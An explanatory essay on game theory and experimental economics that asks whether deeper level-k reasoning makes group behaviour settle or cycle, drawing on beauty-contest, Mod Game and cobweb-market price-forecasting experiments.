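# Does deeper strategic reasoning make group behaviour more or less complex? Level-k thinking, cycles and convergence

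## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Often the best choice depends on what other people will choose. A trader wants to sell before other traders do, and a driver wants the road that other drivers have left empty. Game theorists call these situations games and the people in them players. Some players assume that the others will repeat their past choices. Others reason a step further, assuming that everyone has noticed the same pattern, and try to stay ahead. Researchers disagree about how a group behaves when its members reason more deeply in this way. A long-standing view in economics is that shallow habits and reactions produce bubbles and cycles, while deeper reasoning leads the group to settle down. The cognitive scientists Frey and Goldstone (2013) challenged this view in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, with experiments in which deeper reasoning appears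 to keep a group's choices cycling.

### Best responses and equilibria

A player's best response is the choice that earns her the most, given what she expects the others to choose. For example, in Hawk–Dove, also called chicken, two players each choose Hawk or Dove. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (Levin and Zhang, 2022) uses a version in which two Doves earn 30 each, two Hawks earn nothing, and a Hawk who meets a Dove earns 70 while the Dove earns 20. The best response to Dove is therefore Hawk, which earns 70 instead of 30, and the best response to Hawk is Dove, which earns 20 instead of nothing.

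A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Hawk–Dove has two equilibria in which one player chooses Hawk and the other Dove. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random, playing Dove with probability 1/3 and Hawk with probability 2/3. Against an opponent who mixes this way, Hawk earns 70/3 on average and Dove earns (30 + 20 + 20)/3, which is also 70/3, so neither player gains by choosing one of them more often. Rock-Paper-Scissors has only a mixed equilibrium, in which each throw has probability 1/3. When play converges in such a game, the probabilities stop changing but the throws still vary from round to round.

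*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) separates two assumptions behind equilibrium: that players choose rationally given their beliefs, and that their beliefs about one another are correct. Models of limited reasoning usually keep the first assumption and drop the second.

### Learning from the past and reasoning about others

Adaptive learning means adjusting choices or forecasts to past outcomes without modelling how others reason. A Rock-Paper-Scissors player who throws Paper because the opponent threw Rock last time is learning adaptively. A well-studied version is fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past choices. Adaptive learning does not always converge. In *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Krishna and Sjöström (1995) showed that, in games where one player's gain is not simply the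 other's loss, fictitious play in general cannot converge by cycling through strategies to a mixed equilibrium in which both players randomise over more than two strategies.

In *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000) contrast an adaptive learner, who responds to her own experience and ignores other players' payoffs, with a sophisticated player, who forecasts everyone else's behaviour and best-responds to the forecast. Anticipatory learning is a modest form of sophistication in which the player still adjusts gradually, but responds to the moves she predicts others will make next instead of their past moves.

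Level-k reasoning is the standard way to measure strategic sophistication. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random or repeating last round's choice. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. The level-0 choice is called the anchor, and a player's depth of reasoning is the number of best-response steps she takes from it.

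The usual illustration is the beauty contest, a game in which players pick numbers from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50, so a level-1 player guesses 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player 15. Each further level of reasoning brings the guess closer to the only equilibrium, in which everyone chooses zero.

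In Hawk–Dove, the steps of reasoning never settle on one choice. Against an opponent who chooses by tossing a coin, Hawk earns 35 on average and Dove 25, so a level-1 player chooses Hawk. A level-2 player responds to Hawk with Dove, a level-3 player responds to Dove with Hawk, and so on. Two players at the same odd level both choose Hawk and earn nothing, however high that level is.

In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues, a player expects her opponents to be a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true relative proportions, rather than all exactly one level below her. The proportions come from a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average number of reasoning steps. If that average is 1.5, a step-2 thinker in the beauty contest takes 40 per cent of her opponents for level 0 and 60 per cent for level 1. She expects an average guess of 40 and so guesses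 about 27, where a level-2 player would guess 22.

What players believe about each other's depth of reasoning can determine whether behaviour settles as they reason further. In a market-entry game, players simultaneously decide whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. Under strict level-k beliefs, players at odd levels enter when there is room for more than half of the group and stay out when there is room for fewer, and players at even levels do the reverse. If players instead believe the others are a mixture of lower levels, the deeper thinkers fill the gaps they expect the shallower ones to leave. Total entry then follows the market's capacity fairly closely, much as it does in experiments.

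Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to 60 games from five data sets to estimate how many steps of reasoning people use. The median estimate was 1.55, and half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. The researchers propose 1.5 as a working figure for new games. Estimates varied widely even within beauty contests, from 1.0 for a group of chief executives to 3.7 for game theorists. They also describe the depth of reasoning people show in their choices, which may be less than they are capable of. A player who can reason all the way to zero, but expects the others to stop at 33, still does best by choosing a number near 22.

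Authors number the steps differently. In research on theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs and intentions to others, a zero-order agent doesn't model anyone's reasoning but still best-responds to the behaviour it expects from experience. That is one step, so "zero-order theory of mind" corresponds to level 1. Some economists likewise call the adaptive learner level 1, which is consistent if the anchor is last round's choice. Frey and Goldstone's step-0 player repeats her own previous choice. In games whose choices lie in a row or a ring, they infer a player's depth from the hop, which is the distance between her choices in consecutive rounds. Their papers call the hop "rate".

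### What one more step does to a choice

Whether further steps lead towards equilibrium is often a matter of arithmetic. In many games the best response is a straight-line function of what the others choose. Let x\* be the equilibrium choice. A player who expects the others to choose y then does best to choose

x = x\* + b(y − x\*)

where the slope b is the amount by which her best choice moves when the choice she expects from the others rises by one unit. Let the anchor lie at a distance d from equilibrium. A level-1 player expects x\* + d and chooses x\* + bd. A level-2 player expects x\* + bd and chooses x\* + b²d. Every further step multiplies the distance by b once more, so a level-k player chooses

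x\* + bᵏd

In a beauty contest with many players, x\* is 0, b is 2/3 and d is 50. Three steps give 50 × 8/27, or about 15.

Research on markets uses a closely related quantity called the feedback slope, which is how far the outcome moves when everyone's expectation rises by one unit. Suppose farmers who expect a price one pound higher plant so much more that the price falls by 50 pence. The feedback slope is then −0.5. A forecaster paid for accuracy does best to predict the price that the other forecasts will produce, so in a large market b equals the feedback slope.

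The table shows how far the choice at each level is from equilibrium when the anchor is 10 units above it. A minus sign means the choice is below equilibrium.

| Slope b | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 10 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| −0.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.3 | 0.6 |
| −1 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| −1.5 | 10 | −15 | 22.5 | −33.8 | 50.6 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 |

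Each extra step shrinks the distance if the slope b is between −1 and 1, and increases it if b is below −1 or above 1. If b is negative, each level also lands on the opposite side from the previous one.

If all players take k steps from last round's average, each round multiplies the group's distance from equilibrium by bᵏ, where b is the slope. With a slope of −0.8 and a start 10 units above equilibrium, a level-1 group alternates between the two sides as it converges, through −8, 6.4 and −5.1. A level-2 group approaches from one side, through 6.4, 4.1 and 2.6, so the second step removes the oscillation and speeds up convergence. With a slope of −1.5 and the same start, the second step replaces a growing oscillation with faster movement away from equilibrium in one direction, through 22.5, 50.6 and 113.9. When all players reason at the same level, depth changes the speed and shape of the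 path, but the slope alone determines whether the group converges to equilibrium.

The result depends on strict level-k beliefs. Under the cognitive hierarchy model, with an average of 1.5 steps and the troublesome slope of −1.5, step-1, step-2 and step-3 thinkers starting from the same anchor choose at distances of −15, 7.5 and 1.7 from equilibrium. The step-3 thinker expects some opponents to choose too high and others too low, and these errors largely cancel in her forecast. The effect of deeper reasoning on a group therefore depends on how deeply the reasoner expects others to think.

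When choices are arranged in a circle, further reasoning does not bring a player closer to a final choice. In Frey and Goldstone's Mod Game, for instance, players choose among 24 numbers arranged in a ring, and each number beats only the one just below it, with 1 beating 24. From an anchor of 10, a level-1 player chooses 11, a level-2 player 12 and a level-3 player 13. No number is a best response to itself, so each further step of reasoning gives the player a reason to move again.

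### Four meanings of "complex"

Both sides of the dispute call behaviour "complex", a word that can mean at least four things. *Cognitive mechanisms for human flocking dynamics* (Frey and Goldstone, 2015) calls social dynamics complex when they arise from the players' own interactions and do not converge on a fixed set of strategies. It also describes such dynamics as unpredictable, which is a separate property.

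The broadest meaning is failure to settle at an equilibrium. A group can fail in this sense without its behaviour changing over time. In one-off beauty contests, the average guess typically lies between 20 and 35, well away from the equilibrium of zero, but a game played once has no path. In a repeated game, a group might settle at a point that is not an equilibrium, or never settle.

A group cycles when it passes through the same sequence of states again and again. If a process settles into a closed loop instead of at a point, mathematicians call the loop a limit cycle. A chaotic process follows a fixed rule with no randomness, yet its path never repeats, and two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different paths. Someone who knows the rule can forecast a chaotic group's next few moves, but not its moves far into the future.

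The fourth meaning, being hard for an observer to predict, is distinct from the other three. A group that cycles from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back never settles, but anyone who has watched two rounds can predict the next one. Players at the mixed equilibrium of the same game have settled completely, yet an observer can't expect to guess their next throw correctly more than one time in three.

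Experimenters have used regular patterns in unsettled play to make predictions. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, used two versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors with a fourth strategy called Dumb. Each version has a single mixed equilibrium, which is stable under learning in one version and unstable in the other. In the unstable version, learning similar to fictitious play leads away from equilibrium and into a loop called a Shapley polygon. The share of time that play spends on each strategy in this loop is the time average of the Shapley polygon, or TASP. It gives a precise prediction that the experimenters could compare with the equilibrium prediction.

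A steady cycle is therefore evidence of complexity in the first two senses only. It does not support chaos, and it counts against unpredictability. Frey and Goldstone sometimes claim more than this. In 2013 they presented their cycles as lending credence to predictions of chaos in financial markets, and in the later paper they conclude that human intelligence may be as likely to raise as to lower the unpredictability of economic outcomes. Their definition of complexity supports the claim about settling better than it supports either of these claims.

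### Who holds which view

Frey and Goldstone trace the damping view at least as far back as John Maynard Keynes. In their account, "animal spirits" are the adaptive impulses that stir up markets, and rational thought counteracts them. Keynes's own position in 1936 was more complicated. He defines animal spirits as "a spontaneous urge to action rather than inaction", in a passage reprinted by Teaching American History, an online document collection, and treats them as a source of instability separate from speculation. But he did not want calculation to replace them, and warns that enterprise will die away if animal spirits fail and people have only mathematical expectation to go on.

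Keynes's account of speculation fits the opposite side of the dispute better, because in it deep reasoning about other people's reasoning adds to the market's instability. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, he argues that competition among expert investors does not correct the errors of an ignorant public, because the experts put most of their skill into foreseeing what the market will pay a few months ahead. It makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment worth 30 if the market will value it at 20 in three months' time. Keynes compares these investors to entrants in a newspaper contest who must pick the faces that the other entrants will pick, which is where the beauty contest gets its name. Such investors have reached "the third degree", anticipating what average opinion expects average opinion to be, and he believed that some went further.

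The damping view has firmer support in later theory. Selten (1991), in *Anticipatory Learning in Two-Person Games*, proved that players who anticipate their opponents' next adjustment can make a mixed equilibrium stable where plain adjustment leaves it unstable, if the payoffs meet a certain condition and adjustment is slow. For experimental support, Frey and Goldstone cite work by Camerer, Ho and Chong on mixtures of adaptive and sophisticated players, which they read as showing that iterated reasoning helps learning models reach equilibrium as fast as people do. But the finding Camerer and colleagues report is about how well models fit behaviour in particular games. Such a mixture describes and predicts choices in repeated beauty contests and trust games better than a purely adaptive model does.

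The cognitive hierarchy paper by Camerer and his co-authors shows that, as the average number of steps grows, predicted play approaches any equilibrium that players can find by repeatedly eliminating choices that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The beauty contest has such an equilibrium, but the result does not extend to all games. In *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, Camerer and Fehr (2006) add that outcomes can be close to equilibrium when deep thinkers erase the effects of players who think very little, or far from it when deep thinkers find it profitable to mimic those players.

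Frey and Goldstone hold the driving view. In their first paper, they report that groups playing the Mod Game cycle at a pace consistent with about two steps of reasoning. In their second, they extend the claim to two more games and describe the behaviour as flocking, in which members of a group come to share both their choices and the size of their hops. They also propose that the norm each group develops limits how deeply its members reason more than their mental capacity does.

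The driving view is also weaker than its name suggests. Frey and Goldstone argue that deeper reasoning can sustain cycles, not that it always does, and Selten's theorem is compatible with that. A single well-documented cycle among deep reasoners would refute the claim that depth always calms a group, but it would not show that depth caused the cycle. On a ring, players who take just one step from last round's choice also cycle, only more slowly. Showing that depth drives the motion requires comparing the group with one that reasons one step less in the same game, and finding that the shallower group comes to rest or at least closer to it.

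## The repeated beauty contest: guesses that converge

When a group plays the beauty contest several times, its guesses reliably fall towards the equilibrium of zero. A group that never reasoned more than one step ahead would also end up at zero, but more slowly. So although the game is the standard tool for measuring depth of reasoning, the fall does not by itself show that players reason their way to equilibrium.

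### Rules and equilibrium

The target in a beauty contest is the average guess multiplied by a fixed number p, which is 2/3 in the usual version. Everyone knows p. The player closest to the target wins a fixed prize, tied winners share it, and the other players get nothing.

Zero is the only equilibrium. If the highest guess in a group were 30, the average could not exceed 30, so the target could not exceed 20, and anyone guessing 30 would do better with a lower number. The same argument rules out any other highest guess above zero.

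A player can also reach zero by elimination. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and no higher guess is worth making. If everyone sees this, the target cannot exceed 44.4, and repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6 and so on down to zero. Game theorists call this iterated dominance. Level-k reasoning starts instead from 50 and passes through 33, 22 and 15. Both procedures lead to zero, but through different numbers, so people's guesses are evidence of which one they use.

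*Iterated dominance and iterated best response in experimental "p-beauty contests"* (Ho, Camerer and Weigelt, 1998) illustrates the game with a long, thin country whose natural attractions all lie at its northern tip. Developers choose where to build resorts, knowing that an airport will go at the average location of the resorts and attractions, and that the resort closest to the airport will gain extra tourists. If there are half as many attractions as resorts, the airport's distance from the tip is two-thirds of the resorts' average distance. Each developer therefore wants to build somewhat north of the others, which pushes their choices north until all of them are at the tip.

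Keynes's newspaper contest corresponds to p = 1. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same number, whatever that number is. Every step of reasoning from 50 gives 50 again, so experimenters need a different multiplier to distinguish depths of reasoning.

### First guesses

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran ten sessions. In each, the same 15 to 18 people played four rounds. The multiplier was 1/2 in three sessions, 2/3 in four and 4/3 in three. After each round she wrote all the guesses, their average and the target on a blackboard. The prize in each round was 20 Deutschmarks, about $13 at the time.

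With a multiplier of 2/3, the average first guess was 36.7, which put the target at about 25. With a multiplier of 1/2, the average was 27 and the target 13.5. Nobody in these seven sessions opened with zero, which would have been well below the target. Almost half of the first guesses were close to the numbers reached by one or two steps of reasoning from 50, and no more than a tenth were at three steps or beyond. About a quarter of the players with a multiplier of 2/3 chose numbers near 22, close to the target.

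Iterated dominance would require players to start their reasoning from 100, but Nagel concludes that most did not. The sessions with a multiplier of 4/3 support this conclusion. Multiplying 100 by 4/3 gives a number outside the permitted range, so starting from 100 cannot explain why guesses in those sessions clustered between 50 and 100.

More recent evidence also supports an anchor near 50. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) reports a one-round game in which players suggested guesses to teammates, and the researchers used this communication to identify how each player reasoned. Of the 72 participants, 11 showed no strategic reasoning, and their suggestions averaged 49.8. In an earlier experiment with the same method, 17 such players averaged 62.4, so 50 is an approximation that may not suit every group. Only three of the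 72 participants identified the equilibrium.

Even expert strategists rarely start near zero. In *A Unified Model of Learning to Forecast*, Evans, Gibbs and McGough (2024) cite one-round experiments in which chess grandmasters' guesses averaged more than 30.

### The fall towards zero

The table gives the median guess in each of Nagel's four sessions with a multiplier of 2/3.

| Session | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
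|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 29 | 14 | 10 |
| 5 | 35 | 17 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 28 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 7 | 33 | 20 | 12.5 | 8 |

The medians fell by 70 to 91 per cent over the four rounds. With a multiplier of 1/2 they fell by 88 to 98 per cent, and by the last round more than half of the guesses were below 1. Even then, only three of the 48 players chose exactly zero.

Averages are less reliable than medians because one extreme guess can move them. A single guess of 100 in a group of 16 adds about six points to the average. In one session with a multiplier of 1/2, the average rose from 3.8 to 13.0 in the last round while the median fell from 3.3 to 0.57.

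Ho and colleagues used 55 smaller groups (three to seven people each) and more rounds (ten). In the games with an equilibrium of zero, the multipliers were 0.7 and 0.9. Guesses again started far from equilibrium and moved towards it over the rounds. People who had already played another version of the game converged faster. Frey and Goldstone later reanalysed these data together with Nagel's for signs of flocking.

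### What the fall proves

If every player takes one step from last round's average, the average is multiplied by 2/3 every round. A player in Nagel's experiment could do this without thinking about anyone else, by copying the last target from the blackboard. If every player takes two steps, the multiplier is 4/9. The table compares both paths with the mean of Nagel's four session averages.

| Round | One step per round | Two steps per round | Nagel's sessions |
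|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| 2 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 23.9 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 7.2 | 15.9 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 9.2 |

The real averages stay close to the one-step path, so convergence is not evidence that players' reasoning gets deeper, or even that they think about each other's reasoning. Deeper reasoning makes guesses converge to zero faster, but they also converge without it.

Evans and colleagues prove a general version of this point for markets and games in which the outcome is a straight-line function of the average forecast. In their model, the anchor can move towards recent outcomes, and players can switch to whichever depth would have forecast the last outcome best. If the feedback slope is between −1 and 1, the group reaches equilibrium when the anchor moves and every player's depth is fixed, and also when depth rises and the anchor is fixed. In their simulations, convergence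 can be much faster when both change.

A simulation without level-k players produces a similar result. In individual evolutionary learning, each simulated player has a set of possible choices, varies them at random and keeps those that would have earned high payoffs in earlier rounds. *Individual evolutionary learning in repeated beauty contest games* reports that the algorithm, at its standard settings, reproduces the main features of play in several repeated experiments, including Nagel's.

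Whether depth grew during Nagel's sessions depends on the anchor, the number from which steps are counted. A guess of 15 in the third round is three steps from 50, but only about one step from the second-round average of 23.9. Measuring every guess from 50 would show depth rising even in a group that always took one step from the previous round's average.

Nagel therefore measured depth from the previous round's average. Two steps was the most common depth in every round, whether the multiplier was 1/2 or 2/3. With a multiplier of 2/3, it accounted for 31, 46 and 48 per cent of guesses in rounds two, three and four. She found no support for the idea that depth increases with experience.

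Her figures do show some movement around that peak. With a multiplier of 2/3, the share of guesses at one step or less, including those above the previous average, fell from 49 per cent in round two to 34 per cent in round three and 19 per cent in round four. The share at three steps or more was 19 per cent in rounds two and three, then rose to 33 per cent in round four. Evans and colleagues read the wider literature as showing that players in repeated guessing games tend to move to higher levels, but they too call the change sluggish.

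The late increase is hard to interpret, because each step covers a narrower range of numbers as guesses approach zero. By round four, the range for two steps was only 2.9 wide on average, so a player could move up a level by lowering her guess a point or two, without reasoning any differently. Nagel's participants also wrote down fewer precise calculations after the first round, and most wrote only that the average would fall.

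She prefers an explanation in which players correct their last mistake. A player's adjustment factor is their guess divided by the previous round's average. If the last average was 30 and a player guesses 20, the factor is 0.67. If the new average is 21, the target is 14, and a factor of 0.47 would have been exactly right. The theory predicts that the player will use a factor below 0.67 in the next round. Among players who had just won nothing, 73 per cent of changes went in the predicted direction.

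Some of that agreement would arise by chance. A player whose factor is unusually high in one round will probably have a lower one in the next, even if she guesses at random. Still, the theory helps explain why depth might stay the same. In the first three rounds, the winning target was about two steps from the anchor in at least five of the seven sessions, so players already taking two steps had little reason to change.

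### Players who anticipate others' learning

With the 2002 version of their learning model, Camerer and colleagues tried to distinguish between players who merely learn and players who expect others to learn, using data from the experiments by Ho and colleagues. They started from a model called experience-weighted attraction (EWA), in which each possible guess has a score. A guess gains points for what it earned, or for part of what it would have earned, and older results gradually lose weight. Players choose higher-scoring guesses more often.

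Adaptive players only learn from past rounds, while sophisticated players best-respond to the guesses they expect this learning to produce. The model has one parameter for the share of sophisticated players and another for their belief about that share.

About a quarter of inexperienced subjects were estimated to be sophisticated, compared with about three-quarters of those who had played another version of the game. Sophisticated players in both groups underestimated how many others were also sophisticated. The inexperienced ones behaved as if there were no others, which put them roughly one step ahead of the adaptive players.

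Adding sophisticated players improved both the model's fit and its predictions, especially for experienced subjects. Adaptive players tend to guess numbers that would have won the previous round, so their guesses lag behind the falling target. The extended model can account for people who expect the target to fall again and guess below its last value.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters to the group. Suppose adaptive players guess 2/3 of the last average and sophisticated players guess 4/9 of it. Starting from 50, the average takes ten more rounds to fall below 1 if no players are sophisticated, eight if a quarter are, six if three-quarters are, and five if all are.

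The estimates are the best evidence here that depth of reasoning grows with experience, but they do not show what the players were thinking. A player who notices that the average has been falling by a third and extends the trend makes much the same guess as one who works out how everybody else is learning. It is hard to tell the two apart from choices made during a steady fall.

### Announced changes

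An announced change of rules can distinguish them, because it gives people something to reason about before any new trend exists. Evans and colleagues used this idea in an experiment with 372 people, divided into 62 markets of six, who forecast prices for 50 rounds. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts and knew the equation that determined the price. In the markets with positive feedback, the price was a constant plus half the average forecast, plus a small random shock.

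The constant began at 60, which put the equilibrium price at 120. In some markets the experimenters announced that the constant would rise to 90 in round 20, which moved the equilibrium to 180. By then the price had settled near 120, so someone who relied on past prices, or on their trend, would again forecast about 120. A level-1 player anchored on 120 would forecast 90 + 120/2 = 150. A level-2 player would forecast 165, and a level-3 player 172.5.

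Across all treatments, including those with negative feedback, the researchers could match 50 to 70 per cent of participants in the announcement rounds to one of levels 0 to 3 or to the equilibrium, depending on how closely a forecast had to match. This figure includes level-0 participants, who had not responded to the announcement, so it overstates the share who reasoned ahead. More participants fitted a level-k pattern in later announcement rounds.

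Experience did not always make people reason more deeply. Some of the deepest reasoners made large forecasting errors and then took fewer steps of reasoning. For example, if the average forecast after the announcement is 150, the price will be about 165, so someone who forecast the new equilibrium of 180 will be about 15 too high. With positive feedback, prices still returned to equilibrium within a few rounds.

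*An experiment on a multi-period beauty contest game* (Hanaki and Takahashi, 2026) also studies responses to announcements. Participants forecast several future periods at once, so the researchers can see how each forecast changes when news arrives. Participants react to shocks that have been announced but have not yet happened, which someone learning only from past outcomes would not do. This is evidence that they look ahead, though not necessarily that they reason about how far ahead others look.

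### A multiplier above 1

When the multiplier is above 1, each step moves a guess up. With a multiplier of 4/3, the first two steps from 50 are 66.7 and 88.9. The third would be 118.5, which is outside the range, so players who get that far choose 100.

In Nagel's three sessions with this multiplier, the average first guess was 60.1. If everyone had reasoned one step ahead of the previous average each round, the average would have risen to 80.2 in round two and 100 in round three. With two steps per round, it would have reached 100 in round two. Only 16 per cent of players chose 100 in round two, but 59 per cent did in round three and 68 per cent in round four, and the median was 100 in the last two rounds. Some players who chose lower numbers wrote that they were trying to pull the average down again, or that a shared prize was too small to make the obvious answer worth choosing.

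Zero is still an equilibrium in this version, since the target is zero if everyone guesses zero. But once the average is above zero, best responses move the group further from zero. Evans and colleagues prove that when the slope is above 1, the outcome grows without limit, whether players adapt, reason more deeply or do both. Nagel's groups settled because the rules capped guesses at 100.

Ho and colleagues used this feature to vary how many steps of reasoning it takes to reach the equilibrium. In some of their games, players chose numbers from 100 to 200, with a multiplier of 1.1 or 1.3, and the equilibrium was 200. With 1.3, a player can reach 200 in three steps, by ruling out everything below 130, then below 169, then below 200. With 1.1, it takes eight steps.

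## Price forecasting in a cobweb market: when extra steps overshoot

In a cobweb market, an extra step of reasoning can take a forecast further from equilibrium, whereas in the beauty contest each extra step brings a guess closer. The cobweb is economists' standard model of goods that take time to produce, such as crops. Growers must decide how much to plant before they know the price. If they expect a high price, they plant a lot, and the large harvest brings the price down. A forecaster who anticipates this predicts a low price, but if everyone does, the harvest will be small and the price high.

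When supply reacts strongly to forecasts, each further step of reasoning overshoots by more than the last. Experimental markets of this kind still tend to settle, though some take dozens of rounds.

### The price equation

If supply and demand are both straight lines, the price that clears the market is

price = μ + α × average forecast

plus a small random shock for things like the weather. The constant μ is the price buyers would pay if growers expected to earn nothing and planted nothing. The number α is the feedback slope. Suppose growers bring two extra tonnes to market for every pound they add to their forecast, while buyers take one extra tonne for every pound off the price. The price must then fall by two pounds to clear the extra crop, so α is −2.

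In equilibrium, the forecast and the price both equal μ/(1 − α). With μ = 60 and α = −2, this is 20, since a forecast of 20 produces a price of 60 − 2 × 20 = 20. The economist John Muth used this market in 1961 to illustrate rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts are as accurate as the structure of the economy allows. Economists have since studied two ways growers might arrive at such forecasts.

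### Learning from prices and reasoning without them

Growers might simply learn from experience. One well-studied form of adaptive learning is to forecast the average of all past prices. This leads to equilibrium for every α below 1, as Bao and Duffy explain in *Adaptive versus eductive learning* (2016). After t periods, a new price moves the average by only 1/t of the gap between them. Period t therefore multiplies the forecast's distance from equilibrium by

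1 − (1 − α)/t

When α is strongly negative, the first few multipliers can be below −1, so the forecast swings from one side to the other. As t grows, the multiplier rises to between 0 and 1, so the distance shrinks. If α is above 1, every multiplier is above 1, so the distance grows.

Growers might also work out the equilibrium before trading. In *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis*, Guesnerie (1992) asked when they could do so by "forecasting the forecasts" of others. An equilibrium that people can reach by this reasoning alone is called eductively stable.

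The reasoning resembles iterated dominance in the beauty contest. Ignoring the random shock, if μ = 60, no price can be above 60, so no sensible forecast is higher. If α is −0.5, forecasts of at most 60 mean a price of at least 30. Once everyone knows that, the price can be at most 45, then at least 37.5, and the range narrows toward the equilibrium of 40. If α is −2, forecasts of at most 60 imply only that the price is at least −60, which rules out nothing. In a large market, the range narrows to the equilibrium only if α is between −1 and 1.

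Even then, each step relies on everyone knowing that everyone else has taken the previous one. This requirement can be too strict for a whole economy. Evans, Guesnerie and McGough (2019), in *Eductive Stability in Real Business Cycle Models*, found that eductive stability never holds in a standard business cycle model, and concluded that adaptive learning must play a role.

Level-k reasoning depends on the same slope, but it starts from an anchor instead of from the limits of what is possible. The table compares it with averaging for two slopes, each with an anchor 5 above equilibrium. The level-k columns show the forecasts that people at different depths of reasoning would make in a single period, while the averaging columns show one group's forecasts over four periods.

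| Level (or period) | Level-k, α = −2 | Averaging, α = −2 | Level-k, α = −0.5 | Averaging, α = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (period 1) | 25 | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| Level 1 (period 2) | 10 | 10 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Level 2 (period 3) | 40 | 25 | 41.3 | 39.4 |
| Level 3 (period 4) | −20 | 20 | 39.4 | 39.7 |

With α = −2, a level-1 forecaster expects others to forecast 25 and so predicts 60 − 50 = 10. A level-2 forecaster predicts 60 − 20 = 40, and a level-3 forecaster 60 − 80 = −20. Prices cannot be negative, so the level-3 forecast would be zero. The level-4 forecast would then be 60, the level-5 forecast zero, and higher levels would keep alternating between the two.

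The averaging group also begins with forecasts of 25 and then 10, which produce prices of 10 and 40. Its third forecast is the average of those prices, 25, which produces another price of 10. Its fourth is the average of all three prices, 20, which is the equilibrium.

Long memory steadies this group. Forecasters who expected last period's price to return would reason just as shallowly, but their forecasts would go from 25 to 10 to 40 and then hit the floor at zero. With α = −0.5, by contrast, both reasoning and averaging lead to 40.

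### Forecasters alone and in groups of three

Bao and Duffy tested these predictions with 176 people at the University of Amsterdam. Each participant advised an imaginary farm by forecasting its product's price for 50 periods. In 53 markets, one person's forecast determined the price, and in the other 41, the average of three people's forecasts did. The constant μ was 60 in every session, while α was fixed within each session at −0.5, −0.9, −2 or −4.

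The experimenters kept the price equation on the screen and set no time limit, so participants had the information and time to work out the equilibrium. They earned up to 50 cents a period for accurate forecasts, and nothing if they missed by more than 7. Because they were paid for accuracy instead of farm profits, they had no incentive to restrict supply and push the price up.

The researchers counted a market as converged once its average forecast came within 3 of the equilibrium price and stayed there for good.

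| α | Equilibrium | Groups converged by period 5 | Average periods, groups | Single forecasters converged by period 5 | Average periods, single forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 40 | 10 of 10 | 2.1 | 11 of 14 | 4.4 |
| −0.9 | 31.6 | 9 of 10 | 7.1 | 8 of 12 | 8.2 |
| −2 | 20 | 3 of 11 | 17.3 | 8 of 13 | 8.8 |
| −4 | 12 | 0 of 10 | 40.3 | 12 of 14 | 5.5 |

Two of the ten groups with a slope of −0.5 and three of the ten with −0.9 were at equilibrium from the first period, but none of the 21 groups with steeper slopes were. One group with a slope of −2 never met the test for convergence.

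All ten groups with a slope of −4 appear in the category for periods 21 to 50. This may overstate how well they settled, because the same category seems to include the failed market with a slope of −2. Over the last 25 periods, the average forecasts in the −4 markets had a variance of 55, or a typical deviation of more than seven points. Some of these groups must have settled very late, if they settled at all.

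Bao and Duffy take the eventual convergence as evidence for adaptive learning and against the eductive theory. They also think each theory may describe part of what people do, since the eductive condition correctly separates the markets that converge quickly from those that converge slowly.

A steep slope alone does not slow convergence. With α = −4, single forecasters converged in 5.5 periods on average and groups in 40.3. Someone who just averages past prices would produce the same kind of path in either setting, so uncertainty about the other two forecasters is a likely cause of the delay. But a single forecaster also controls the price and can find the equilibrium by trying numbers until one proves correct, so some of the difference may have little to do with reasoning about others.

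The size of the group also changes what deep reasoning can achieve. In a group of three, a forecaster's own number is a third of the average. If she allows for this, her best forecast moves by

α(N − 1)/(N − α)

for every unit by which the average of the others' forecasts moves, where N is the number of forecasters. With three forecasters and α = −2, this is −0.8. Each step of reasoning then brings her closer to equilibrium, so the slope of −2 does not clearly separate the two theories. With α = −4 it is about −1.14, and further steps lead away. Bao and Duffy added the −4 markets for this reason, after a referee suggested it. For a single forecaster the expression is zero, as there is nobody else to predict.

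Plain averaging correctly predicts where the groups end up, but not how they get there. Without random shocks, it would reach equilibrium by the fourth period when the slope α is −2 and by the sixth when α is −4, while the groups took about 17 and 40 periods. When the researchers simulated averaging from each group's first forecast, the mean squared gap between simulated and actual forecasts was 0.3 for an α of −0.5, 22 for −2 and 70 for −4.

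Individual forecasts support the same conclusion. The researchers classified participants as adaptive if their forecasts stayed close to the average of past prices, and as eductive if they forecast the equilibrium price in period 1. Of 21 people in groups with a slope of −2, none were adaptive, 4 were eductive and 17 were neither. In a questionnaire afterwards, eight reported relying on past prices, and another eight calculating from α or ruling out unlikely numbers. Many people seem to have learned from prices other than by averaging all of them, perhaps by giving recent prices more weight or by reasoning a step beyond them.

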